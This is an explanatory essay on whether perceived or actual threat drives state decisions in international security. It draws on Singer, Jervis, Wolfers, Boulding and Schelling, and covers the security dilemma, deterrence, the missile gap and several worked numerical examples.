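# Perceived and actual threat in international security: does a misjudged intention count as much as a real one?

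## What "perceived" and "actual" threat mean

In international relations, threat perception is the process by which governments judge how much danger other states pose to them. This judgement affects whether they arm, whom they ally with and sometimes whether they attack, and it can be wrong. The *actual threat* is the harm that another state is able and willing to do, whatever anyone believes about it. The *perceived threat* is the harm that decision-makers believe that state is able and willing to do. Scholars have argued since the early Cold War about which of the two determines how states act, and so about whether a misjudged intention counts as much as a real one.

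Early in this century, the administration of George W. Bush began deploying systems to shoot down incoming missiles, and justified them as protection against a limited attack by states such as Iran or North Korea. Russian and Chinese planners saw the systems as part of a possible attack on their own countries. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) describes their worry that missile defence could also help an attacker. If the United States struck first and destroyed most of an enemy's nuclear missiles on the ground, a defence too thin to stop a full salvo might still stop the few that were left. Trusting one American president would not have settled the matter for Chinese leaders, since nothing guaranteed how the next would act. The two sides disagreed about what Americans might one day do with the same equipment.

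### Capability times intention

Defence analysts often use the formula "threat equals capability times intent", where capability means what a state is able to do, above all with its armed forces. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Singer's version describes a belief, because both factors are estimates, but the analysts' version drops the word "estimated" and so seems to describe the threat itself.

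Suppose a government has two neighbours. The northern one could destroy 100 targets, and the government thinks there is a 5% chance it will ever try. The southern one could destroy only 10, but the government puts the chance at 80%. Multiplying the two numbers gives a perceived threat of 100 × 0.05 = 5 from the north and 10 × 0.8 = 8 from the south, so the government worries more about the southern neighbour, which has a tenth of the strength. If each neighbour gains the means to hit 20 more targets, the northern figure rises by 1 and the southern by 16. If the government instead comes to think the north is four times as likely to attack, the northern figure rises from 5 to 20, even though the north's capability hasn't changed.

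The product is also zero if either factor is zero. Singer, writing about disarmament, proposed reducing capability by transferring weapons to United Nations custody. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell. Canada is an even clearer case of missing intent, since the United States could overrun it but hardly any Canadian official worries about that.

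The formula is rough. Intent has no natural unit, and multiplying the factors treats them as separate when governments often infer one from the other. In the example, a government that saw the north acquire 20 more missiles might well raise its estimate of northern intent from 0.05 to 0.1. The perceived threat would then rise to 12, whereas the extra missiles alone would have raised it to 6. Chinese planners reasoned in a roughly similar way about the American shield. Worst-case planning distorts the formula more because it sets intent at 1 for everyone. The north then scores 100 and the south 10, which reverses their ranking.

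### Why intentions are hard to see

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) gives the usual definition of the second factor, intention, as the ways in which a state feels it will "act in a wide range of future contingencies". Most of these are answers to questions that have not come up yet, such as what a cabinet would do if an ally collapsed or a rival mobilised, rather than worked-out plans. Jervis conceded that leaders may not know the answers themselves, but he set that difficulty aside. It matters when measuring an actual threat, because a leader who sincerely expects to keep the peace may turn out to be wrong about himself. It is safer to define intention by how the state *would* act, whatever its leaders now expect.

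An intention defined this way leaves much poorer evidence than a missile does. A satellite can photograph a silo but not a decision that a government has yet to face, and governments keep secrets and sometimes try to deceive. Jervis compared the analyst's position to looking at a sphere with one eye. A golf ball close by and a basketball far away can form the same image on the retina, and the viewer can't tell them apart without other clues. In the same way, a neighbour that arms out of fear can look like one that arms out of ambition.

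The difference between judging weapons and judging intentions is one of degree. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) also lists serious misjudgements of capability; few people expected the German offensive of 1940 to defeat France. But war eventually reveals the military balance, whereas intentions may remain unclear even when historians can see every record. Before the First World War, two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, wrote opposing memoranda about what Germany wanted. Some eighty years later, Jervis concluded that we still cannot be sure whether the answer that guided British policy was correct.

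This makes it hard to say when a government has misperceived. A *misperception* is a belief about another state that does not match the facts, but Jervis points out that one can judge a belief by what later came to light or by the information its holder had at the time, and the two judgments often differ. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, correctly concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. Jervis doubts that Vansittart reasoned better, or from more evidence, than the colleagues who disagreed with him. Estimates of probability are even harder to judge. The government in the invented case gave its northern neighbour a one in twenty chance of attacking, and if the north never attacks, that does not refute the estimate. A reasonable estimate that turns out wrong therefore differs from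 a careless or biased one, even when both lead to the same policy.

### Safety and the feeling of safety

In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, Arnold Wolfers (1952) made the same distinction from the viewpoint of the state that feels threatened. In an objective sense, security is "the absence of threats to acquired values", and in a subjective sense it is the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. Acquired values are what a nation already has and wants to keep, above all its independence and territory. A state can have one kind of security without the other. For much of their history Americans had both, and giving little thought to defence did them no harm. Wolfers thought that the government and the public were slow to notice the growing danger in the years before the Second World War, and by 1952 he suspected that they were becoming too fearful.

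Wolfers complicated his own distinction by cautioning that nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively, so it always remains a matter of judgement. After the First World War, the French asked for extra guarantees against Germany. Other members of the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective assessment of how safe France really was, but none was available. Wolfers credited the French with more foresight than the British, who were ready to give short-run guarantees even though the French expected the danger to become acute only after some ten years.

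Yet he did not conclude that all fears are equally justified. He remarked that the British plainly had less reason to worry about the French air force in the 1920s than about Hitler's in the 1930s. That seems sensible, because even without a way to measure danger, people can sometimes tell at the time, and more often afterwards, that one danger was greater than another.

### The security dilemma

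A false fear can arise without anyone being careless or malicious. The classic account of this is the *security dilemma*, in which steps that a state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Such steps can include new weapons and, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?*, military alerts and new alliances.

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has reason to fear attack or domination by the others, so each acquires power to escape the power of the rest. This makes the others less secure and compels them to "prepare for the worst", which renews the first group's fear and repeats the cycle. The argument doesn't require any group to want conquest.

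The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time by asking why wars look so different to later generations. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he wrote that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while the historian, long afterwards, often finds two parties, each half in the right, caught in a "terrible predicament". Butterfield did not suppose that they were innocent, only that they were no more greedy or wilful than usual.

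Booth and Wheeler contrast Herz, who traced the problem to a situation in which groups must "kill or perish", with Butterfield, who traced it to a failure of imagination. Butterfield thought that leaders who know they mean no harm cannot enter into the other side's fear of them. Such leaders get a *second-order belief* wrong, meaning a belief about what the other side believes. Butterfield thought the failure incurable and, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual distrust. Mikhail Gorbachev is a difficult case for that view. Booth and Wheeler argue that he began to understand how Soviet forces frightened the West and offered to eliminate the most threatening of them, which helped to wind down the Cold War.

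Their own contribution is to split the predicament into two decisions. The first, the *dilemma of interpretation*, is whether the other side is a *security seeker*, which is arming to protect itself and would leave others alone if it felt safe, or an *aggressor*, which is arming to change things by force and would expand even if it felt safe. The second, the *dilemma of response*, is whether to deter the other side or reassure it. The British government of the mid-1930s faced both over Germany. It could confront the new regime and perhaps intensify a nationalism that the Versailles treaty had already stirred up, or accept German rearmament and risk falling behind.

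Either reading can be mistaken, and the consequences differ. Leaders who respond with force to a state that only seeks security may start a *spiral*, in which each side takes hostile steps out of fear of the other. If all the parties wanted only security and all end up less secure, Booth and Wheeler call the result a security paradox. Leaders who trust an aggressor leave themselves open to coercion. Booth and Wheeler hold that leaders who have concluded that the other state is a definite threat face a strategic challenge rather than a dilemma, though scholars dispute which cases belong in each category.

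### Four things "operative" can mean

The operative threat, whether perceived or actual, is the one that would change the answer to a given question if it changed and everything else stayed the same. Which one is operative therefore depends on the question.

The outcome being explained may be a decision. If American intentions towards China had been entirely different in 2005, but every Chinese belief about them and all the evidence had stayed the same, planners in Beijing would have made the same choices. Only a change in their beliefs could have led them to choose differently. A police officer who mistakes a toy gun for a real one likewise reacts as if it were real.

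Beliefs alone do not determine outcomes. An interceptor that misses will not stop a warhead, however confident a president is in it. Some false beliefs also change less than one would expect. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, with the balance in their favour. On that reading, their error greatly affected when the war came and on what terms, but had little effect on whether it came.

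The distinction also affects what a government should try to change in its rival. Wolfers placed states along a line. At one end are states that will attack whenever they expect to succeed, and only enough strength to deter or defeat them brings safety. At the other end are states that no opportunity would tempt, and building up forces against them does harm because the fear it creates leads to countermoves. The right policy therefore depends on the rival's real intentions, which nobody knows for certain. Wolfers thought that the rivals who cause serious concern usually fall between the two, nearer the dangerous end, and he recommended combining strength with an effort to remove their reasons for attacking. If the rival is a security seeker, one of those reasons is its own estimate of the threat it faces, so the perception most worth changing may be the rival's.

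Last, "operative" can refer to what justifies the use of force. A belief that fully explains an attack may still fail to excuse it, and the difference between a reasonable mistake and a careless one matters most here. Suppose a government bombs a missile site on good evidence that its neighbour is about to launch, and the evidence turns out to be wrong. Even if we understand exactly why the leaders gave the order, we still have to decide whether they wronged the people at the site.

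## The case that perception alone drives decisions

Perceived threat has its best claim to be operative when the question is why a government made a particular decision, such as to mobilise its army or join an alliance. Several scholars have held that here the actual threat has no separate part to play. Their argument has three steps:

1. Leaders can act only on what they believe. A fact that nobody in the government has noticed cannot enter into the government's choice.
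2. Suppose two situations look exactly the same to a leader, who wants the same things in both and sees the same options. The leader will make the same choice in both, even if the rival means harm in one and not in the other.
3. So once we know what the leader believed and wanted, finding out what the rival really intended tells us nothing more about why the leader made that choice.

Philosophers of science would say that the belief "screens off" the facts from the choice, meaning that the facts affect the choice only by affecting the belief. Suppose a government must decide whether to arm against a neighbour in 100 invented cases, and the neighbour is hostile in 50 and harmless in the other 50. The government judges correctly 80% of the time and arms whenever it believes the neighbour is hostile. It will then arm against 40 of the hostile neighbours and 10 of the harmless ones, so the neighbours'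 real intentions predict its decisions fairly well. But it arms in all 50 cases where it believes the neighbour is hostile, including the 10 where it is wrong.

The argument concerns the moment of choice. Its three steps allow for a hostile neighbour and a harmless one to look alike on Monday but quite different by Friday, when the hostile one has moved troops to the border.

### National images and the psychological milieu

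The economist Kenneth Boulding reached this view through mathematical models of hostility in *National Images and International Systems* (1959). Lewis Richardson had modeled pairs of nations with equations in which each nation's hostility grows faster the more hostile the other is. Boulding thought such models useful but only a rough first approximation, because a nation reacts to the hostility it thinks it sees. He wrote that "it is always the image, not the truth, that immediately determines behavior".

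A model's prediction can change if nations respond to perceived rather than actual hostility. Boulding illustrated relations between nations on a scale from 5 (very friendly) to −5 (very hostile), and he observed that most nations believe their enemies are more hostile to them than they are to their enemies. Suppose two nations both stand at −2, and every year each matches the hostility it sees in the other. If both see accurately, they stay at −2. If each sees the other as one point more hostile than it is, they move to −3 after a year, −4 after two and −5 after three, though each meant only to match the other.

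Boulding used "image" to mean more than a belief about a rival. An image also includes the leader's feelings and values, the options the leader has in view, and how the leader ranks them. This broad definition makes the argument easier to defend, because two leaders with the same image would have no reason to choose differently. It also makes the argument harder to test. If the image includes everything in a leader's mind that bears on the choice, the claim that the image determines the choice is almost true by definition.

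Boulding thought that people form their image of their nation mostly in childhood, within the family, and that in long-established nations the leaders share the popular image rather than impose it. He said schools reinforce this image by teaching the nation's own history in detail and other countries' in outline. He called the result "basically a lie", or at least a distortion of perspective. If he was right, a minister's view of a neighbouring country may depend as much on childhood lessons as on anything the neighbour has done recently.

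Yet one of Boulding's own examples suggests that images can also follow events quite quickly. He noted that Americans had seen Germany and Japan as enemies and Russia, for a while, as a valuable friend, but that by the late 1950s, fifteen or twenty years later, these views had reversed. Germany and Japan had by then acquired new governments and become American allies, so the newer image of them was hardly an illusion. Boulding accepted that people with a wrong image may revise it when their expectations are disappointed. If their revisions tend towards the truth, he reasoned, image and truth will presumably coincide in the long run, but he left open whether they do.

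Harold and Margaret Sprout, political scientists at Princeton, came to a similar conclusion by studying geography. In *Environmental factors in the study of international politics* (Sprout and Sprout, 1957), they held that terrain, climate or resources can affect a decision only through the minds of the people who make it. A mountain range may protect a country from invasion, but it will not make the country's government bolder unless the government knows about the range and trusts its protection. The Sprouts called the world as decision-makers see it the *psychological milieu* and distinguished it from the operational milieu, the world in which a decision takes effect. American Foreign Relations' *Decision Making* shortens the term to "psychomilieu" and credits the couple's 1956 monograph with pioneering its study.

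Cohen (1979), in *Threat perception in international crisis*, treats the perception of threat as the step between one state's action, such as massing troops, and another state's response. Leaders who see no threat in the troops will not mobilise, however dangerous the troops are, while leaders who do see one may mobilise even if the troops are only on exercise. Oren (2025), in *How leaders perceive security dangers*, credits Cohen with identifying several conditions that dispose leaders to see threats, including mistrust between the two governments and a sense of being vulnerable to that particular opponent. The same troop movement could therefore alarm one neighbour and hardly trouble another.

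Ole Holsti's *The belief system and national images* starts from the premise that decision-makers act on their image of a situation rather than on objective reality. It examines how firmly John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State for most of the 1950s, held his image of the Soviet leadership. Dulles tended to attribute conciliatory Soviet moves to weakness rather than goodwill, so even a cut in Soviet forces did little to reassure him.

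Sociologists have a broader version of the claim. *The Social Construction of Reality*, a textbook chapter, credits it to William I. and Dorothy Thomas, who wrote in 1928, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Their example was a prisoner who had killed several people who talked to themselves in the street, because he mistook the movement of their lips for insults. The American Sociological Association's *William I. Thomas* calls the concept the "definition of the situation", meaning roughly how people interpret a situation before they act.

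The dictum covers consequences of every kind, which is more than the three-step argument can support. A government that believes its army is the strongest in the region may go to war because of that belief, but the belief won't win the war. EBSCO's *The Thomas Theorem* reports a different objection from structural-functionalist sociologists, who explain people's reactions by the social structures they live in. A small country next to a large one may well be fearful because of its position. But this explains where a belief comes from, and someone who thinks belief alone drives decisions can accept that the small country's size makes its leaders arm by making them afraid.

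### The toy gun

A common illustration of the argument is a police officer who faces someone holding what looks like a pistol. The object is either a toy or a real gun, and the officer takes it for one or the other. There are four combinations:

| The object | What the officer believes | What the officer does | Danger to the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | It is a toy | Talks to the person | None |
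| Toy | It is a real gun | Draws, and may fire | None |
| Real gun | It is a toy | Talks to the person | Serious |
| Real gun | It is a real gun | Draws, and may fire | Serious |

The reaction always follows the belief. An officer who believes a gun is real draws, and one who believes it is a toy does not, whichever it actually is.

The danger, however, depends on the actual object. An officer who mistakes a real gun for a toy may be killed. The example therefore supports the claim that perception determines the officer's reaction, but not that it determines how the encounter ends. It also does not show that an officer who shoots someone holding a toy was justified, since self-defence law generally requires the mistaken belief to be reasonable.

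Real beliefs are seldom as definite as the ones in the table. In *Nuclear deterrence, part II*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) discusses nuclear threats using a similar case, in which someone points a realistic fake pistol at an unarmed thief and yells at him to drop a stolen phone. The thief doesn't have to believe that the owner will shoot, because "fear requires a lot less than belief", and a moderate probability might be enough. Similarly, suppose the police officer will draw if there is more than a 10% chance that the gun is real. If the officer puts the chance at 20%, the officer will draw despite thinking that it is probably a toy. The reaction depends on the officer's estimate and on how much the officer stands to lose. A government can likewise arm against a neighbour that it thinks is probably peaceful.

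A leader's sense of danger can also change from day to day. Oren objects that most work on threat perception treats it as fixed, even though leaders are not conscious of every danger all the time and the same danger does not always feel the same. To explain a decision by perception, we would need to know what was on the leader's mind at the time, which we cannot learn from a general record of the leader's opinions.

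### Where the comparison breaks down

The officer who mistakes a toy gun for a real one is wrong about capability, meaning what the object can do, and anyone can check that afterwards by picking it up. The nearest equivalent between states may be the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had pulled well ahead in long-range missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Psychology of Deterrence* (2014), Henry Kissinger, then an academic and later Secretary of State, was one of many who believed in it. Discovering that the gun is a toy would normally end the officer's fear, but Americans kept worrying about nuclear weapons after the gap turned out to be imaginary, because the technology was advancing so fast that nobody could be confident about what would come next.

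Most disputes about threat are over intentions. For most of the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union doubted that the other's weapons were real. Each was like an officer who meets someone with a loaded gun that is not pointing at anyone. Examining the gun would not help, because the officer needs to know what the person is going to do, and the person may not have decided.

Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) quotes the scholar Shiping Tang, who traces the security dilemma to the fact that even two peaceful states cannot be sure of each other's "present or future intentions". The toy-gun case leaves out future intentions, because a toy stays a toy but a peaceful government can lose power or change its mind. A government that arms out of fear may also make its neighbour more hostile, whereas the officer's fear cannot turn the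 toy into a real gun.

Misjudging an enemy's capability also tends to cause different problems from misjudging its intentions. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, separates the two for that reason and traces several routes from misperception to war. A government that underestimates an enemy's army may attack out of overconfidence. One that overestimates an enemy's hostility may strike first, and one that underestimates it may fail to prepare. Levy also includes misjudgements of third states, such as a wrong guess about whether an ally will join in.

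None of this refutes the three-step argument, since leaders who misjudge intentions are still acting on what they believe. But the comparison makes it look easy to tell a false threat from a true one. When the dispute is about intentions, an observer may have nothing tangible to check. This is one reason citing NATO's peaceful aims does little to rebut an argument like the political scientist John Mearsheimer's, that what counts about NATO's expansion is how Moscow saw it.

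### Bluffs that deter

Perception also matters when a government decides what to try to change in its rival. Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening to punish it, so the threat has to influence the attacker before the attack takes place. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* contrasts this with brute force, which a state uses to overcome an enemy's strength. The power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because the expectation of more violence makes the other side comply.

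Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* (1966) takes an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies London anarchists with explosives walks past the police unharmed because he carries a bomb and keeps his hand on the trigger. His companion wonders why the police believe he would blow himself up. The chemist replies that he is protected by "the belief those people have in my will" to use the bomb, not by the bomb itself. This is closer to the situation of states than the toy gun is, because nobody disputes that the bomb is real, but the police can't inspect the chemist's will. As long as they believe in it, they leave him alone and never learn whether they were right.

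Kissinger applied this idea to nuclear strategy in *The Necessity for Choice*. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk, he wrote that a bluff the enemy believes deters better than "a bona fide threat taken as a bluff". Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* breaks down the punishment an attacker expects into its perceived cost and the perceived probability that the defender will inflict it. Suppose an attacker values a province at 30 and thinks a war over it would cost 100. If the defender fully intends to fight but the attacker puts the chance of that at only 10%, the expected cost is 10 and the attacker invades. If the defender has no intention of fighting but the attacker puts the chance at 50%, the expected cost is 50 and the attacker does not invade.

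If deterrence fails, the defender's real intention matters again, because a sincere defender will fight for the province and a bluffer will give it up. Kissinger warned of a similar problem, a gap between deterrence and the strategy that a government is prepared to carry out if deterrence fails.

Schelling also asked how a government gets others to believe its threats. Saying that it will fight does not make this true, and may not convince anyone even when it is true. His best-known answer is to burn one's bridges. An enemy who thinks you will retreat may keep advancing, but if you destroy the bridge behind you, he can see that you have no choice but to fight. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island that would have been very hard to evacuate under fire. In such cases a government changes its rival's belief by changing the facts, and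 Schelling thought that the United States gives up options partly to acquire the intentions it wants others to see.

A show of resolve may work for a while even if the facts do not support it. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling remarked that Khrushchev may not have had any rockets at the time. He accepted that such displays can be effective, but doubted that a government expected to behave responsibly could keep them up.

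A threat can also change the intentions of the government that makes it. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. This fit poorly with his administration's policy of keeping its responses in proportion to the provocation. Kennedy meant to influence Soviet perceptions, but American officers and officials heard him too. Schelling thought that the announcement alone must have made full-scale nuclear war somewhat more likely if a single missile had exploded.

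### Is the claim a truism?

Jervis accepts that deterrence depends on perceptions "in the most elemental sense", but he thinks this point deserves little attention unless people are blind, because logically an actor must perceive another's behaviour to be influenced by it. He focuses instead on how perceptions often differ from reality, and from other actors' perceptions, in partly systematic ways.

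The government that judged its neighbours correctly 80% of the time shows why this objection matters. If its accuracy rose to 100%, its decisions would still depend on its beliefs, but a historian could work out every decision from the neighbours' real intentions alone. If its accuracy fell to 50%, those intentions would not help predict its decisions. The three-step argument holds in both cases, so we cannot use it to judge which is closer to reality. For that we need to know how often governments are wrong, and in what circumstances.

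Some of Jervis's cases show that beliefs can explain a decision without explaining its outcome. In 1907 and 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt exaggerated the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to help him by restraining the Japanese. British officials instead concluded that Washington was the one that needed a warning, and they became less willing to cooperate against Japan. Roosevelt and the British each acted on their own beliefs, but his policy failed because he was wrong about what the British believed.

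Leaders can also predict correctly that an opponent will fight but misjudge how long it will keep fighting. Japan's leaders knew that attacking Pearl Harbor would bring war with the United States, but many expected a limited war that would end in a settlement and leave Japan in control of East Asia. Hitler made a similar mistake when he invaded Poland in 1939. He foresaw that the British and French would declare war, but thought they would probably give up once he had conquered the country. The British and Americans made little effort to correct these expectations because it did not occur to them that anyone could doubt they would keep fighting.

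A threat can fail even when the other side believes it. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam credible. According to Jervis, their real mistake was to underestimate how much the North valued reunification, for which it was prepared to fight the threatened war. Earlier in the century, Theodore Roosevelt warned the two sides in a Cuban conflict that he would send in troops if they raided American property. Each side thought intervention would help it, so both began harassing Americans.

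Jervis suspects that mistakes about what the other side values do less damage than mistakes about whether it will carry out its threats, though he admits that scholars know remarkably little about how governments judge this. He is more confident about why leaders are slow to notice either kind of mistake. His explanation, which is close to Butterfield's, is that they assume everyone can see that their intentions are peaceful. In the 1930s British politicians argued over whether a sound economy or a large army would do more to deter Hitler, and neither camp tried as hard as it could have to find out what Hitler thought.

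There is some evidence about when perceptions are likely to matter most. Jervis argued in his earlier work that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when that information is ambiguous. American Foreign Relations reports a similar finding by the political scientist Margaret Hermann, that leaders' personal characteristics are more likely to affect policy when the situation is ambiguous or the stakes are very high, and when the leader can act freely within the government. Unlike the three-step argument, these claims could be disproved by evidence.

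Testing the claim that perception drives decisions requires a measure of perception that does not depend on the decision itself. If our only evidence that a leader felt threatened is that he mobilised the army, we explain nothing by saying that he mobilised because he felt threatened. One way to avoid this circularity is content analysis, the systematic coding of what leaders say or write. *Decisions, Events and Perceptions in International Crises* (1975) deals with this method, and its first volume is about measuring perceptions to predict conflict. The method does not fully solve the problem, because leaders who have already decided to fight have good reason to talk about threats, so their statements may partly reflect that decision.

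## The case that real intentions and capabilities still matter

Leaders' beliefs might explain every choice they made, but they could not explain what happened when the leaders acted. An army whose map shows an open mountain pass will still have to stop if snow has blocked it. Real conditions like the snow, which Sprout and Sprout placed in the operational milieu, limit what a decision can achieve whether or not anyone noticed them beforehand. There is therefore a strong case that the actual threat is the one that matters for explaining outcomes.

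In 1914, many European governments believed that attackers had the advantage over defenders and that conquest would be easy. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued in 1984 that this mistaken belief caused the First World War. This helps to explain why governments attacked, but it does not explain why the attacks failed. Foreign Affairs' *Fear Factor* (2024) recounts how machine guns and trenches proved the belief wrong.

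A government can also escape the consequences of its errors if the real threat is smaller than it believed. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, describes how President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger took office fearing an arms-control deal that would ban missile defences but not limit the weapons that could destroy American missiles on the ground. They ended up agreeing to much the same thing. Kissinger also accepted what he thought was a minimal enlargement of Soviet missile silos, without understanding that it would permit a new generation of much deadlier missiles. The United States would have been badly exposed if the Soviet Union had been as dangerous as the two men believed, but they had been too pessimistic about Soviet capabilities and intentions.

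Those who stress perception can answer that the operational milieu, the actual conditions a state faces, includes other people's perceptions. In July 1914 German leaders wrongly hoped that Britain would stay neutral. But what British ministers did depended on how they judged Germany, so British beliefs were part of the reality that defeated the German plan. Snow and machine guns, by contrast, have the same effects whatever anyone believes about them. Capabilities therefore set firmer limits on outcomes than intentions do, since a rival's intentions may shift with its beliefs.

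### Where beliefs come from

The claim that leaders act on what they believe doesn't explain why they believe it. Often the cause is something the other state has actually done, such as annexing a province or massing troops. In those cases the actual threat also helps explain the decision, because it led to the belief. The hypothetical government that judged its neighbours correctly 80% of the time could do so only because hostile and harmless neighbours behaved differently.

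The philosopher Timothy Williamson makes a bolder claim in a passage from 2000, which Logins quotes in full in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, risking discovery, because he knows there is a diamond in it. A second burglar also correctly believes this, but only because someone told him the diamond was under the bed, when it is actually in a drawer. He looks under the bed, finds nothing and very likely gives up. Both entered the house with a true belief that it contained a diamond, so that belief alone does not explain why the first burglar persisted.

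Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, restate the claim formally in order to dispute it. Williamson holds that in a significant range of cases an action (A) is more likely if the person knows the relevant fact (K) than if they believe it truly without knowing it (B′), or P(A | K) > P(A | B′).

Something similar can happen between states. Suppose a government has mobilised against two neighbours after identical scares, and will stand down against either one after two quiet months in a row. The hostile neighbour does something alarming in 60% of months. The harmless one does so in only 20%, when it happens to hold an exercise near the border. The chance that the next two months are both quiet is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% for the hostile neighbour and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% for the harmless one. The government is therefore four times as likely to stand down against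 the harmless neighbour after those two months, even though it believed the same about both when it mobilised.

Magnus and Cohen reply that explanations citing beliefs do just as well. They draw on a widely held view that only what is inside a person's head can move that person to act, and whether the diamond is really in the house is a fact outside it. *Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009) adds an exact double of the first burglar, who is equally convinced and behaves the same way, although a freak physical event has made his belief false. The burglar who gives up also had different beliefs from the start, since he thought the diamond was under the bed. Anyone who knew everything the two original burglars believed could have predicted which of them would leave.

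Logins defends Williamson, arguing that none of the proposed substitutes for knowledge explains such cases better. Williamson's strategy is to construct, for each substitute, a case in which the difference between it and knowledge affects what the person does. Logins adds that knowledge also explains some emotions. A caller who knows you are at home will probably take offence if you don't answer the door, while one who guessed correctly will probably conclude that you are out.

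The example of the two neighbours holds whichever side of this dispute is right. Each month the government acts on what it believes, as the perception view holds. But the hostile neighbour's real conduct explains why the alarming evidence keeps coming and the belief lasts.

This holds only if the government is paying attention. Jervis thinks domestic pressures can drown out what other states say and do, so a state may react more to itself than to its rivals. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, members of the Bush administration could not bring themselves to see that an occupation was likely to be long and costly. Jervis believes they felt seriously threatened and adjusted their other estimates to match, to gain psychological and political support for the war. How well a rival's real conduct explains a government's decisions therefore depends on how closely the government's beliefs follow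 that conduct, which varies from one government to another.

### What counts as a mistake

The American belief in a missile gap was mistaken because the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than Americans thought. That judgment depends on the actual number of missiles, just as an officer can mistake a toy gun for a real one only if the gun is a toy. So anyone who blames a war on misperception already accepts that there was an actual level of threat that someone misjudged.

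The security dilemma also depends on what states actually intend. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis describes it as a problem facing states that are "satisfied with the status quo". The political scientist Randall Schweller developed this point in a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?" He argued that if every state really wanted only security, none would have anything to fear from the others. If some states are arming for conquest, their neighbours are right to be afraid, and the result is aggression and defence rather than a misunderstanding.

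Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, makes real intentions part of the definition of a security dilemma. One exists only if neither side has malign intentions, meaning that neither seeks power by deliberately threatening the other. Tang therefore describes the early Cold War, from about 1944 to 1948, as a classic spiral but not a security dilemma, because Stalin's Soviet Union was a malign state. He also criticises Paul Roe for treating the conflict in Croatia in the 1990s as a security dilemma, because Tang regards the Croatian leader, Franjo Tudjman, as an aggressor. Tang allows that the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, may have turned Tudjman into one, but does not think this changes the classification.

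The definition becomes harder to apply when a state expands because it is afraid. In the 1930s Japan wanted to dominate Asia partly to gain the raw materials it would need in a future war with the West. Jervis treats this as a security dilemma "in one way", but doubts that good statesmanship could have resolved it, because it is hard to think of anything that would have made Japan feel secure. Tang rejects the idea of defensive expansion. He separates motives, which concern goals, from intentions, which concern the means a state chooses, and he counts conquest as a sign of malign intentions whatever its goal. On the definitions used here, Japan was a security seeker if it would have left its neighbours alone once it felt safe, but this is hard to test if nothing could have made it feel safe.

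A defender of the perception view can accept all this and still say that leaders act without knowing which case they are in. Tang concedes that it is difficult to know what a leader really thinks at the time, but calls that "a totally different issue". It is the main issue for someone explaining decisions. A leader who cannot tell a frightened rival from an ambitious one faces Booth and Wheeler's dilemma of interpretation, even if historians later discover that the rival was an aggressor. Tang thinks they misunderstand the security dilemma. His stricter definition is more useful for working out whether reassurance could have succeeded, but less useful for describing how a situation looked to the people in it.

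### Calming fear and encouraging ambition

Jervis's 1988 article describes two models of how wars begin, which also imply Wolfers's point that the right policy depends on the rival's real intentions. In the *spiral model*, two states that could settle their differences exaggerate each other's hostility, and each relies on threats that confirm the other's fear. In the *deterrence model*, which Jervis also calls the World War II model, an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight. Those states may encourage the error by offering compromises that the aggressor sees as weakness.

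A concession should therefore calm a state that seeks security but embolden an aggressor, while a threat should restrain an aggressor but alarm a state that seeks security. Jervis argues that people who disagree over which model to apply mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions, not about two rival theories. They could accept both models and still recommend opposite policies towards Moscow.

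Some invented costs show how belief and fact each play a part:

| Policy | Cost if the rival is a security seeker | Cost if the rival is an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 0 | 100 |
| Stand firm | 40 | 10 |
| Combine firmness with reassurance | 15 | 30 |

Suppose the government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is an aggressor. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 from conceding, 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37 from standing firm, and 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 30 = 16.5 from combining the two. On this estimate, the government should concede. But if the rival is in fact an aggressor, the government will lose 100, however sensible its estimate was, because the result of its choice depends on the rival's real intentions.

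The "right" policy can mean the best choice on the evidence or the one that would have worked. Which policy would have worked depends only on the facts, but the government cannot be sure which one that is. Jervis advises looking for policies that will not fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong. In the table, the combined policy has the best expected outcome whenever the chance of facing an aggressor is between about 18% and 56%. Jervis admits that neither governments nor scholars have worked out how to combine threats and reassurance well.

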